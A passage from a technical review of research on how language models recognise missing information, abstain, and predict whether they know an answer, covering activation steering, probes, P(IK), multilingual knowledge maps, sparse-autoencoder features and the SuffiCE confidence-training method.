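A probe can detect a difference that has no effect on the output. To test whether their direction had an effect, Lavi and colleagues changed the activation at the chosen layer and position to

*h* + α*v*\*/‖*v*\*‖,

and had another model judge whether the reply was an abstention. In the two-component example, α = 2 moves the answerable input (3, 2) to (4.2, 3.6). This raises its score from 3.4 to 5.4 and takes it over the threshold.

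| Change | Abstained, unanswerable (%) | Abstained, answerable (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction added (α = 2) | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Direction subtracted (α = −2) | 19.4 | 2.0 |

Averaged over both models and all four datasets, adding the direction made the models abstain almost regardless of whether the passage contained the answer. Subtracting it made them answer most of the unanswerable questions, although they still abstained on these far more often than on answerable ones. This is expected, because moving every input by the same amount leaves the differences between inputs unchanged.

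### Missing information or readiness to abstain

The steering results fit two explanations. The direction might represent that information is missing, which would lead the model to abstain. Or it might represent only a readiness to abstain, whatever the reason. The selection procedure favors the second kind of direction because it picks the candidate that most increases the probability of "unanswerable". The prompt also tells the model to abstain when information is missing, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

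Slobodkin and colleagues' classifier worked with an ordinary prompt, when the models mostly answered. This is some evidence that activations contain more than a decision to abstain, but a slight tendency to abstain, too weak to change the output, could produce the same result.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, extracted directions from three datasets with different reasons for abstaining: missing facts (SQuAD 2.0), unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. They added each direction while a model answered a question about what a network called vBNS installed in 1999. According to the passage provided with the question, vBNS installed one of the first OC-48c links in February of that year.

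With the SQuAD 2.0 direction added, the model replied that the text had no information about vBNS installing any OC-48c links in 1999. With the mathematics direction, the model called the question too vague, and with the false-premise direction, it called the question a trick. The directions affected the stated reason as well as the decision to abstain. However, in the first reply the model named the OC-48c links while saying the text didn't mention their installation, so the fact was still available to it. Once a reply begins with "There is no information", the model may also just complete the sentence to fit that opening.

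The three directions also had something in common. Lim and colleagues calculated the single direction that best matched all three, and adding it made the models abstain on 78–100% of questions from these datasets that they had previously answered. On TriviaQA, which played no part in constructing the direction, the figure was 88–93%. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With this direction added, Llama-3.1-8B replied that there was no record of any such person. (The answer is Cleopatra.)

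A difference of averages can also include features unrelated to abstention. In SQuAD 2.0, for instance, the wording of the question alone partly predicts the label. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reduced this problem by using pairs of questions that differed in only one place. One pair asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film is meant. Another asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Directions from such pairs had a larger effect on abstention than directions from unrelated collections of questions.

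In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguous questions and invented subjects had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity only about 0.02 away from zero, so the overlap is small but larger than chance would typically produce. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model abstain less on questions about invented subjects. These questions came without a passage, so the experiment does not directly test missing context, but it is further evidence that different reasons for abstaining share a component.

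Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, came closer to separating recognition from action. They mainly used impossible mathematics and programming questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined but models often give as 0. A single direction separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models. They found a second direction by comparing impossible questions where the model pointed out the problem with impossible questions it answered anyway. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.59. Recognizing that a question is impossible and acting on that recognition therefore seem to be related but partly separate.

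The evidence for missing information is weaker. On pairs from SQuAD 2.0, adding the recognition direction made the models acknowledge that the answer was missing only 4 to 24 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. The four models almost never abstained on these questions without steering, so Du and Hu couldn't reliably test the effect of subtracting the recognition direction. The difference from the 95–97% in Lavi and colleagues' experiment probably has to do with their prompt, which supplied the word "unanswerable", and their choice of the direction that most promoted this word.

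A decisive experiment would vary missing information and abstention independently. For example, researchers could tell a model to guess whenever the text lacks the answer, and to decline every question about sport even if the text contains the answer. A direction that represents missing information should score high when the text is insufficient but the model answers, and low when the text is sufficient but the model declines because the question is about sport. A direction that represents readiness to abstain should do the opposite.

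Steering needs a similar control. The model could reply "A" if the text is sufficient and "B" if it isn't, with the letters swapped in half of the trials. If adding the direction produced more "insufficient" verdicts under both letter assignments, it would be changing the model's judgment about the text, not just making a particular word more likely.

### Whether activations reveal more than the output

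More broadly, researchers disagree about whether activations contain information that the output lacks. Most of the evidence concerns whether an answer is correct rather than sufficiency. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that activations contain more information about correctness than the output reflects.

The main experiment used 50 labelled multiple-choice questions to find a direction in the model's activations from wrong answers to correct ones. A program then chose the answer whose activation projected furthest along that direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method's accuracy on school science questions was 10 to 32 percentage points higher than that of choosing the answer with the highest probability per token. In one model, the projection distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared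 with 0.58 for the probability.

This baseline makes poor use of the output. The probability of an answer's words depends partly on how common the wording is, and models usually do much better when they see all the options and have to pick one. Projection's advantage also disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers of its own to each trivia question. Choosing among them by projection gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%.

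Other studies from 2026 with stronger baselines found small gains or none:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used information from the output. AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.06 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the baseline was already nearly perfect.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with a predictor based on features of the prompt. The probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness, which was within the noise.
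- In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the probability that a model assigned to its own answer being correct detected failures with an AUROC of 0.72–0.84, better than a probe. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave only 0.50–0.59.

The last result helps explain why studies disagree, because "what the model says" can mean either a stated number or the probabilities behind its words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used stated numbers and found that probes did much better. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.18, compared with 0.015 for a probe. Part of the probe's advantage comes from its training on 10,000 labelled questions, which could also have been used to correct the stated numbers. But such a correction would not change how the stated numbers rank the answers, and on a second dataset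 the probe also ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81.

Activations can contain extra information when a model has done only part of a calculation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested this by giving models an ant's path around a grid and a proposed final position. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 at judging the proposed position, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between the possible verdicts. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were close to chance. When models wrote free answers instead, ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as a probe.

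These results only partly carry over to sufficiency. Whether a remembered answer is correct depends on the world, and nothing in the input settles it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the related point that a model's activations must encode whether it will decline to answer, because the model itself determines that, but they need not encode whether its answer is true. Sufficiency is an intermediate case because the model doesn't determine it, but the passage and question, which are both in the input, largely do. Activations could therefore be a good guide to sufficiency even if they add little information about correctness.

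The objection about weak baselines does apply to sufficiency. Lavi and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a threshold for their direction, then compared the direction with the model's written replies, which had no threshold to adjust. A fairer comparison would use the unmodified model's probability of starting its reply with "un", with a threshold chosen on the same examples. In the invented example, any threshold between 0.2% and 4.7% would separate the two passages, even though the model almost never abstains.

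## Detecting whether the model knows an answer without any text

A model can answer some questions from knowledge stored in its parameters alone. A system that has only a question therefore needs to judge whether the model already knows the answer or needs a document. Researchers judge this by sampling several answers from the model and grading them, by asking or training it to predict whether it will be right, or by probing its activations before it writes anything.

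Grading a model's answers requires the correct answers, so it can only be used to find the model's knowledge boundary in advance. When a user asks a new question, detecting whether the model knows the answer requires a prediction or a probe.

### Training a model to predict "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that they know an answer. They called it P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training loss for that question is then

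−20 ln *q* − 10 ln(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the predicted probability. The loss is lowest at *q* = 20/30, so training moves the prediction toward the success rate. The prediction comes from an extra output attached to the model at the last token of the question, and training adjusted the whole model along with it.

Correct guesses count toward the success rate here too. If a model is asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number from that range at random, it is right about three-quarters of the time.

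On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. The same predictor had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training data raised the 0.61 to 0.85.

P(IK) also rose when the model received relevant text, although no training question had come with a source document. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18% with the question alone and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Relevant articles raised the average P(IK) over many trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones.

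All of those articles were relevant, so P(IK) might have risen because the topic matched, not because the answer was present. A test on mathematical word problems is more informative. Hints from a correct solution raised P(IK) the most, hints from an incorrect solution wrongly raised it by a smaller amount, and hints written for a different problem lowered it.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They trained two models of the same size, A and B, on different text, and compared each model's average P(IK) on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A averaged 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B averaged 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right.

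These differences are small. When the researchers trained model A to predict B's successes, it reached an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.872 for B itself. The two models predicted A's successes equally well. The predictor had therefore probably learned mostly how hard a question is for models in general.

### Asking without training

Collecting 30 graded answers per question is expensive. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid it by asking the model whether it can answer the question accurately, yes or no. They don't let it write a reply. Instead, they take the scores *s* that the model assigns to the two words and compute

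P(Yes) = exp(*s*_yes) / (exp(*s*_yes) + exp(*s*_no)).

Scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give a probability of 0.73.

On a set of mathematics problems, the activation at the last layer and last token did not always give the best estimate. The method, Internal Confidence, therefore repeats the calculation for the last few tokens at every layer and takes a weighted average. The weight of a layer or token at distance *d* from the last one is proportional to exp(−*d*²). The last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the rest share the remaining 1%.

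They counted a question as known if the model's single most probable answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC for separating known from unknown questions:

| Model | P(Yes), average | Internal Confidence, average | Trivia | Science | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.642 | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
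| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.609 | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

Averaging over layers and tokens helped the two larger models, but even the best average is far from reliable. A score of 0.671 means the method ranks an unknown question above a known one about a third of the time. It is also poorly calibrated. On trivia, Qwen2.5-14B's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points.

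The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. With Qwen2.5-14B, it took 0.3 seconds per mathematics problem and had an AUROC of 0.668. Letting the model write its solution and using the probability of that solution took 25 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.685. Chen and colleagues describe 0.668 as the best result in this comparison, but their table includes the higher figure.

Asking a model to state its doubts can work much worse than measuring the entropy of its answers. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tested small models from 2023 on three datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. When asked, the models flagged only 16–30% of the unanswerable questions, while a threshold on entropy caught 57–78%. But the threshold correctly classified only 61–80% of the answerable questions, compared with 96–99% when the models were asked. Averaged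 over the two kinds of question, the gap narrows to 67–70% for the threshold against 56–63% for asking, so part of the difference on unanswerable questions is that the models rarely expressed any doubt.

For models that expose token probabilities but not activations, *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate model on questions, answers and token probabilities. The training target for an answer with probability *p* is *p* if the answer is correct and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.9 gets a target of 0.9 if correct and 0.1 if wrong. Answers with probabilities near 0.5 get targets near 0.5 whether they are right or wrong, and the method gives them a separate label for partial knowledge. The large model must generate an answer first, so the method doesn't save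 that computation.

### A map of 791,060 facts

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) applied the sampling method to 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure. A language model that was not being tested wrote one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then answered every question eight times.

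A fact counts as known in a given language if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight usable answers, a fact is known if six or more are correct, weak if two to five are, and unknown if one or none is.

The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the 10% of facts with the most-viewed articles, at least 58% were unknown for each model. In Arabic, the known share rose from 6.5% with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to 12.9% with the 31-billion-parameter version, but 83% of the facts were still unknown.

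Some of the failures were grading errors. A program searched each answer for the correct one or a listed alternative spelling, and two other language models checked a sample of the program's grades. The program's estimated error rate was 5–13%, mostly because it marked correct answers wrong, so the true shares of unknown facts are probably somewhat lower. Lucky successes seem to be rare, because for 91–98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight answers was correct.

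These percentages describe little-known facts about one region, and the models would know far more of the questions in an ordinary trivia set.

### How many samples are enough

If a model's first answer is wrong, the model very likely doesn't know the fact. Labeling facts as unknown on this basis had a precision of 0.91–0.97, measured against labels from eight samples. Labeling every fact as unknown would have a precision of 0.71–0.88, so checking the first answer added 8 to 20 percentage points.

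One sample can't separate known from weak facts, because a weak fact is one the model answers correctly 25–75% of the time, and a single answer is either right or wrong. For facts labeled known or weak using eight samples, the label from one sample matched 57–79% of the time, and the label from four samples matched 88–94% of the time.

Even eight samples are too few for facts near a cut-off. A model with a true success rate of 0.25 on a question will give at most one correct answer in eight about 37% of the time, and the fact will then count as unknown instead of weak. Aijaz and colleagues measured how often labels change by drawing eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 99% of unknown facts and 93% of known ones, but only 60% of weak ones.

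They therefore recommend drawing one sample for every fact, and more only if the first is correct. For Gemma-4-12B, this cuts the time needed to map all the facts from about 39 hours to 7 on a machine with eight GPUs. The saving was only two- to threefold for the two models that reason before answering, because they knew more of the facts and so needed the extra samples more often.

### Probing for knowledge before the first word

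A probe needs no samples once somebody has trained it. Aijaz and colleagues chose 5,000 facts per model, half of them known and half unknown, and trained a linear classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The best layers were at or beyond the middle of each network:

| Model | AUROC | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 16 of 32 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.923 | 33 of 48 |
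| Gemma-4-31B | 0.890 | 39 of 60 |

These scores are much higher than Internal Confidence's, but the probe had labeled examples and an easier test. A fact counted as unknown only if none of the model's eight answers was correct, and the researchers left out weak facts. Users will ask many questions that the model gets right only sometimes, and nobody has measured how well this probe ranks those questions.

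Several controls tested whether the probe relied on superficial features of the questions. A classifier that used only question length scored at most 0.58, and one that used only the article's popularity scored 0.60. When known and unknown questions were matched for length, the probe's score for Gemma-4-31B was 0.831, down from 0.890 but still far above chance. Shuffling the labels reduced the score to about 0.5, as expected.

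A probe on the network's input layer also scored about 0.5, but this control is uninformative because the last token of the prompt is part of the chat template, so its input vector is the same for every question. A better control would be a classifier trained on the words of the question, since some subjects are more obscure than others.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes that control, and its results vary greatly between models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe barely beat predictors based on the question's text. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best of those predictors on two trivia datasets. This difference may be because Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

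This might also help explain why the smallest model in the table above had the highest score. It is the only Llama model there, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

### How far models share the same gaps

Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different developers overlapped more in the facts they didn't know than in the facts they knew, which the paper's title describes as shared ignorance and private knowledge. They measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones.

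However, large sets overlap heavily even by chance. If two models each lacked a random 90% of the facts, 81% of the facts would be unknown to both and 99% to at least one, giving an overlap of 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. The 10% that each knew would overlap by only 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. The measured overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known facts. Relative to chance, the models share known facts more than unknown ones, as expected if models tend to learn the facts that appear most often in their training data.

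The raw overlap still matters to someone who wants to reuse one model's map for another model. Of the facts that one model's map marked as unknown, 76–99% were also unknown to a model from another developer. Using the map to predict these unknown facts was 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the second model knew nothing.

### Reasoning about facts the model lacks

Models that reason before answering often wrote the most reasoning tokens for facts they didn't know. On Arabic questions, Gemma-4-12B averaged 1,062 tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones. gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210, while Qwen3.6-35B showed no such difference.

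In every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens generated for unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This figure is high largely by definition, because a fact counts as unknown only if at least seven of eight answers are wrong. Comparing the same model's share of known facts with more and less reasoning is more informative. Switching reasoning on raised Gemma-4-12B's share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

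The researchers also ran gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on 150,001 facts. Going from low to medium effort raised average token use from 73 to 359 and the share of facts the model knew in Arabic from 11.5% to 14.6%. High effort used an average of 1,420 tokens and reached 16.1% in Arabic, but did slightly worse than medium effort in English. The high-effort results are less certain because about half of the samples ran out of space before the model had finished reasoning. Reasoning recovers some facts, but the gains shrink quickly as effort increases.

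This suggests checking whether the model knows a fact before letting it reason. Aijaz and colleagues simulated such a router using the answers they had already collected. The router draws one answer as a test. If it is correct, the system replies with a separately drawn answer, and otherwise it abstains or searches for a document. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B in Arabic:

| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
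| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 8.5 | 90.3 | 1.1 |
| Always reason, then answer | 11.9 | 87.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer if the test answer was correct | 6.9 | 1.6 | 91.5 |
| Otherwise retrieve a document | 87.3 | 1.6 | 11.1 |

The router reduces wrong answers from 90.3% to 1.6%, but it uses the answer key to check whether the test answer was correct. A system with the key could simply return the correct answer from it and never be wrong. The last row also assumes that every search finds the sentence containing the fact and that the model always uses it correctly. A real router would have to replace the answer key with a probe or some other prediction, and its results would depend on how well that worked for weak facts.

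### The same model abstains differently in different languages

A model's own abstentions are a poor substitute for such a prediction. The next table gives the share of unknown facts for which a model expressed ignorance in at least one of its eight answers:

| Model | Arabic (%) | English (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7 | 0.1 |
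| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7 | 9.6 |

All five models abstained more often in Arabic, but the share of questions whose answers they did not know differed much less between the two languages. The language of a question evidently affects how readily a model abstains, separately from what it knows. A developer who tunes a system's abstentions in one language therefore cannot assume that they will work in another.

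### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Probes can show that activations predict knowledge, but not how the model uses the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

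*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Here *b* is a constant vector, *d*ⱼ is a direction and *a*ⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any given input. Researchers call a direction together with its strength a feature, and many features are active only on a recognizable kind of text.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that weren't specific to one subject, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the features for which this was highest.

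The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The second feature was also active more often than the first on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then changed the features' strengths while a chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. Editing the model's weights so that no part of it could write to that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in some cases the model then invented an answer. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an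 answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation, so the results show what the feature can do when it is unnaturally strong. Strengthening random features served as a control. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the effects followed a similar pattern but were weaker.

The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Certain attention heads copy facts about a person or film from the name to the end of the question, where the model produces the answer. These heads attended less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to well-known names, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve stored facts.

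Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. In ordinary text, it was active where, for example, the cause of a fire was described as "under investigation". It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, so activations contain information about an upcoming error beyond whether the model recognizes a name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to decline questions about a person. Features for familiar names suppress that group and let the model answer. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer during a question about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

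The same thing can happen without any intervention. As VentureBeat reported, the model may recognize a name but lack the fact needed to answer the question. The familiar name suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes something up. This would explain why a model can decline to discuss an obscure person yet confidently invent a detail about a famous one. Detecting whether a name is familiar is therefore not enough to detect a missing fact.

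*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a follow-up from November 2026, found a somewhat different pattern in smaller models. Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It attempted every question about obscure earlier facts and got two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, for example, it confidently named somebody other than Rod Steiger. Answering seems to be the default in this model. The study found features for declining but none for inventing an answer, as one would expect if the model invents answers through the same process it normally uses to answer, but without the fact.

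On questions Qwen3-1.7B had previously got wrong, pushing its activations toward declining made every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations also produced a refusal about a third of the time. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers unchanged. In this model, the direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, not whether the model has the fact.

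## Estimating the chance of a correct answer and deciding whether to answer

The probability that a system's answer will be correct is the most direct guide to whether it should answer. SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), a method introduced by Li and colleagues in October 2026, trains models to estimate this probability before they answer.

### Training on the same question with different evidence

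The first step is to build several evidence states for each question. For patients' notes, every state contains the medical history, and most add some combination of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For three-step questions from MuSiQue, the states contain none, one, two or all three of the supporting paragraphs. Distractors bring the total to three paragraphs in every state except one, which has only the question, so the number of paragraphs doesn't indicate how many are useful.

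Next, the model answers the question ten times for each evidence state, and a program or another language model grades the answers. The share of correct answers for each state, *p̂*, is the training target.

Finally, a copy of the model gets the same question and evidence with a different prompt. This one asks whether the information is sufficient for the model to answer correctly, and it allows two replies: A (answer now) or S (seek more information). The copy doesn't write a reply. A program takes the scores ℓ that it assigns to the two letters and computes the confidence

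*c* = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)).

Training adjusts the copy to minimize

−*p̂* ln *c* − (1 − *p̂*) ln(1 − *c*).

If two of the ten answers were correct, *p̂* is 0.2. A confidence of 0.9 then gives a loss of 1.86, and a confidence of 0.2 gives 0.50, the lowest possible loss for this *p̂*.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss that Kadavath and colleagues used to train P(IK), but the training data differ. P(IK) was trained on questions without any accompanying text, so it could do well just by learning which questions are hard. SuffiCE is trained on each question several times, with different evidence and different success rates, so it also has to learn how the evidence affects the model's chance of answering correctly.

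The method needs fairly few questions but many graded answers. The MuSiQue training set has 200 questions and 1,500 evidence states, which makes 15,000 answers to grade.

### Why calibration is not enough

A model might diagnose a patient's disease correctly 10% of the time from the history alone and 90% of the time once it has a biopsy result. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these two inputs, because the average success rate among inputs with a confidence of 0.5 is 0.5. But its output doesn't help decide whether to order the biopsy. Its squared error on each input is (0.5 − 0.1)² = (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16.

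Li and colleagues proved that the squared error always splits into two parts:

E[(*c* − *p*\*)²] = Eᵢ[(*c̄*ᵢ − *p̄*ᵢ)²] + Eᵢ[ (1 / 2*m*ᵢ²) Σ_{*s*,*t*} δ_{*st*}² ].

Here *p*\* is the true success rate, and *c̄*ᵢ and *p̄*ᵢ are the average confidence and average success rate over the *m*ᵢ evidence states of problem *i*. Eᵢ is an average over problems, weighted by their number of states. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of states *s* and *t*, and

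δ_{*st*} = (*c*ₜ − *c*ₛ) − (*p*\*ₜ − *p*\*ₛ)

is the difference between the change in confidence and the change in success rate. The first part of the error is therefore about how hard the problem is on average, and the second is about whether the confidence changes correctly with the evidence.

For the patient, the average confidence and average success rate are both 0.5, so the first part is zero. Adding the biopsy raises the success rate by 0.8 but doesn't change the confidence, so δ is −0.8 in one direction and 0.8 in the other. The second part is (0.64 + 0.64) / (2 × 2²) = 0.16, which is the whole error. An estimator that output 0.2 without the biopsy and 1.0 with it would be too confident by 0.1 both times, but its confidence would rise by the right amount, so its error of 0.01 would all be in the first part.

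The training loss penalizes inaccuracy both within problems and between them. The mean squared error is at most half the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum, so an estimator with a loss near the minimum must be accurate in both respects. This guarantee covers only the evidence states used to compute the loss.

### How much the training helps

Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE on MuSiQue and two medical datasets, MIMIC and MedQA. MIMIC contains records of real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. MedQA consists of cases from the US medical licensing examination, and the model has to name the diagnosis without a list of options. The answering models were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

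One baseline was the same A-or-S confidence before training. Another was Platt scaling, which shifts and stretches this confidence to fit the success rates in the training set but keeps the inputs in the same order. The table gives averages over the four models:

| Dataset | Brier, untrained | Brier, Platt scaling | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SuffiCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
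| MIMIC | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| MedQA | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by up to 60%, according to the paper's abstract. But Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, achieved about three-quarters of the average reduction on each dataset. Compared with Platt scaling, SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 5–28%. The improvement in AUROC is a stronger sign that the models learned something about the evidence, since Platt scaling can't change the ranking.

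Noise in the targets explains little of the remaining error. Even a perfect estimator would have a Brier score of 0.003–0.008 here, because each target is a success rate estimated from only ten answers.

The researchers also measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rate as evidence was added. On MuSiQue, the correlation rose from 0.27–0.43 before training to 0.61–0.72 afterward. On MIMIC, it reached only 0.39–0.47.

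Within groups of inputs that had the same kind of evidence, such as all MuSiQue questions shown with only their first two supporting paragraphs, the correlation between confidence and success rate was 0.43–0.63 on MedQA but only 0.22–0.26 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, the estimator apparently learned mainly to recognize which paragraphs were present, and much less about which questions the model would answer correctly given those paragraphs.

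A system can use the confidence to answer only the inputs where it is highest. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers when it does so, first with the untrained confidence and then with SuffiCE:

| Share of inputs answered | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97.2 / 100.0 | 93.7 / 99.1 | 55.2 / 68.9 |
| 30% | 93.4 / 98.5 | 77.8 / 84.2 | 45.3 / 56.2 |
| 50% | 89.9 / 95.5 | 65.4 / 74.0 | 39.4 / 42.6 |

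The perfect score on MIMIC is based on 36 inputs. On MuSiQue, nearly a third of the answers were wrong even among the 10% of inputs with the highest confidence, so a system that always answered a fixed share of questions would make many mistakes there.

To test whether the varied evidence mattered, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on complete evidence only, for the same number of steps. Its Brier scores on MIMIC, MedQA and MuSiQue were 0.130, 0.131 and 0.101, compared with 0.098, 0.107 and 0.078 for SuffiCE. Platt scaling did about as well as training on complete evidence, with 0.110, 0.134 and 0.099. Part of SuffiCE's advantage may come from having more distinct examples, because the complete-evidence estimator was trained on one input per problem instead of four to eight.

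### Relevant evidence and decisive evidence

In some MuSiQue questions, each step depends on the one before. One question asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. The first paragraph shows that the religion is Islam, the second that the first convert was Ali, and the third that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari.

With only the first two paragraphs, a reader knows whose arbitrator to look for but not who the arbitrator was. For questions of this kind, the average success rate with these two paragraphs was 0.06, while confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 with SuffiCE. Confidence rose with every supporting paragraph before training, but after training it stayed low until the last one was added.

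The success rate was also high when the last paragraph was present and an earlier one was missing. A paragraph about Ali's arbitrator contains a name that fits the question, and the model may remember the earlier steps or guess that this is the right person. The answering prompt included instructions to use its own knowledge and to guess if unsure. SuffiCE's confidence rose in these cases too. This is correct as a prediction of success, but the text is insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Because a model can answer correctly without support from the text, a system that has to justify its answers from the documents also needs to check whether the documents support them.

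The case of Hirschsprung disease gives a more detailed picture of what Qwen3.5-9B learned:

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, SuffiCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

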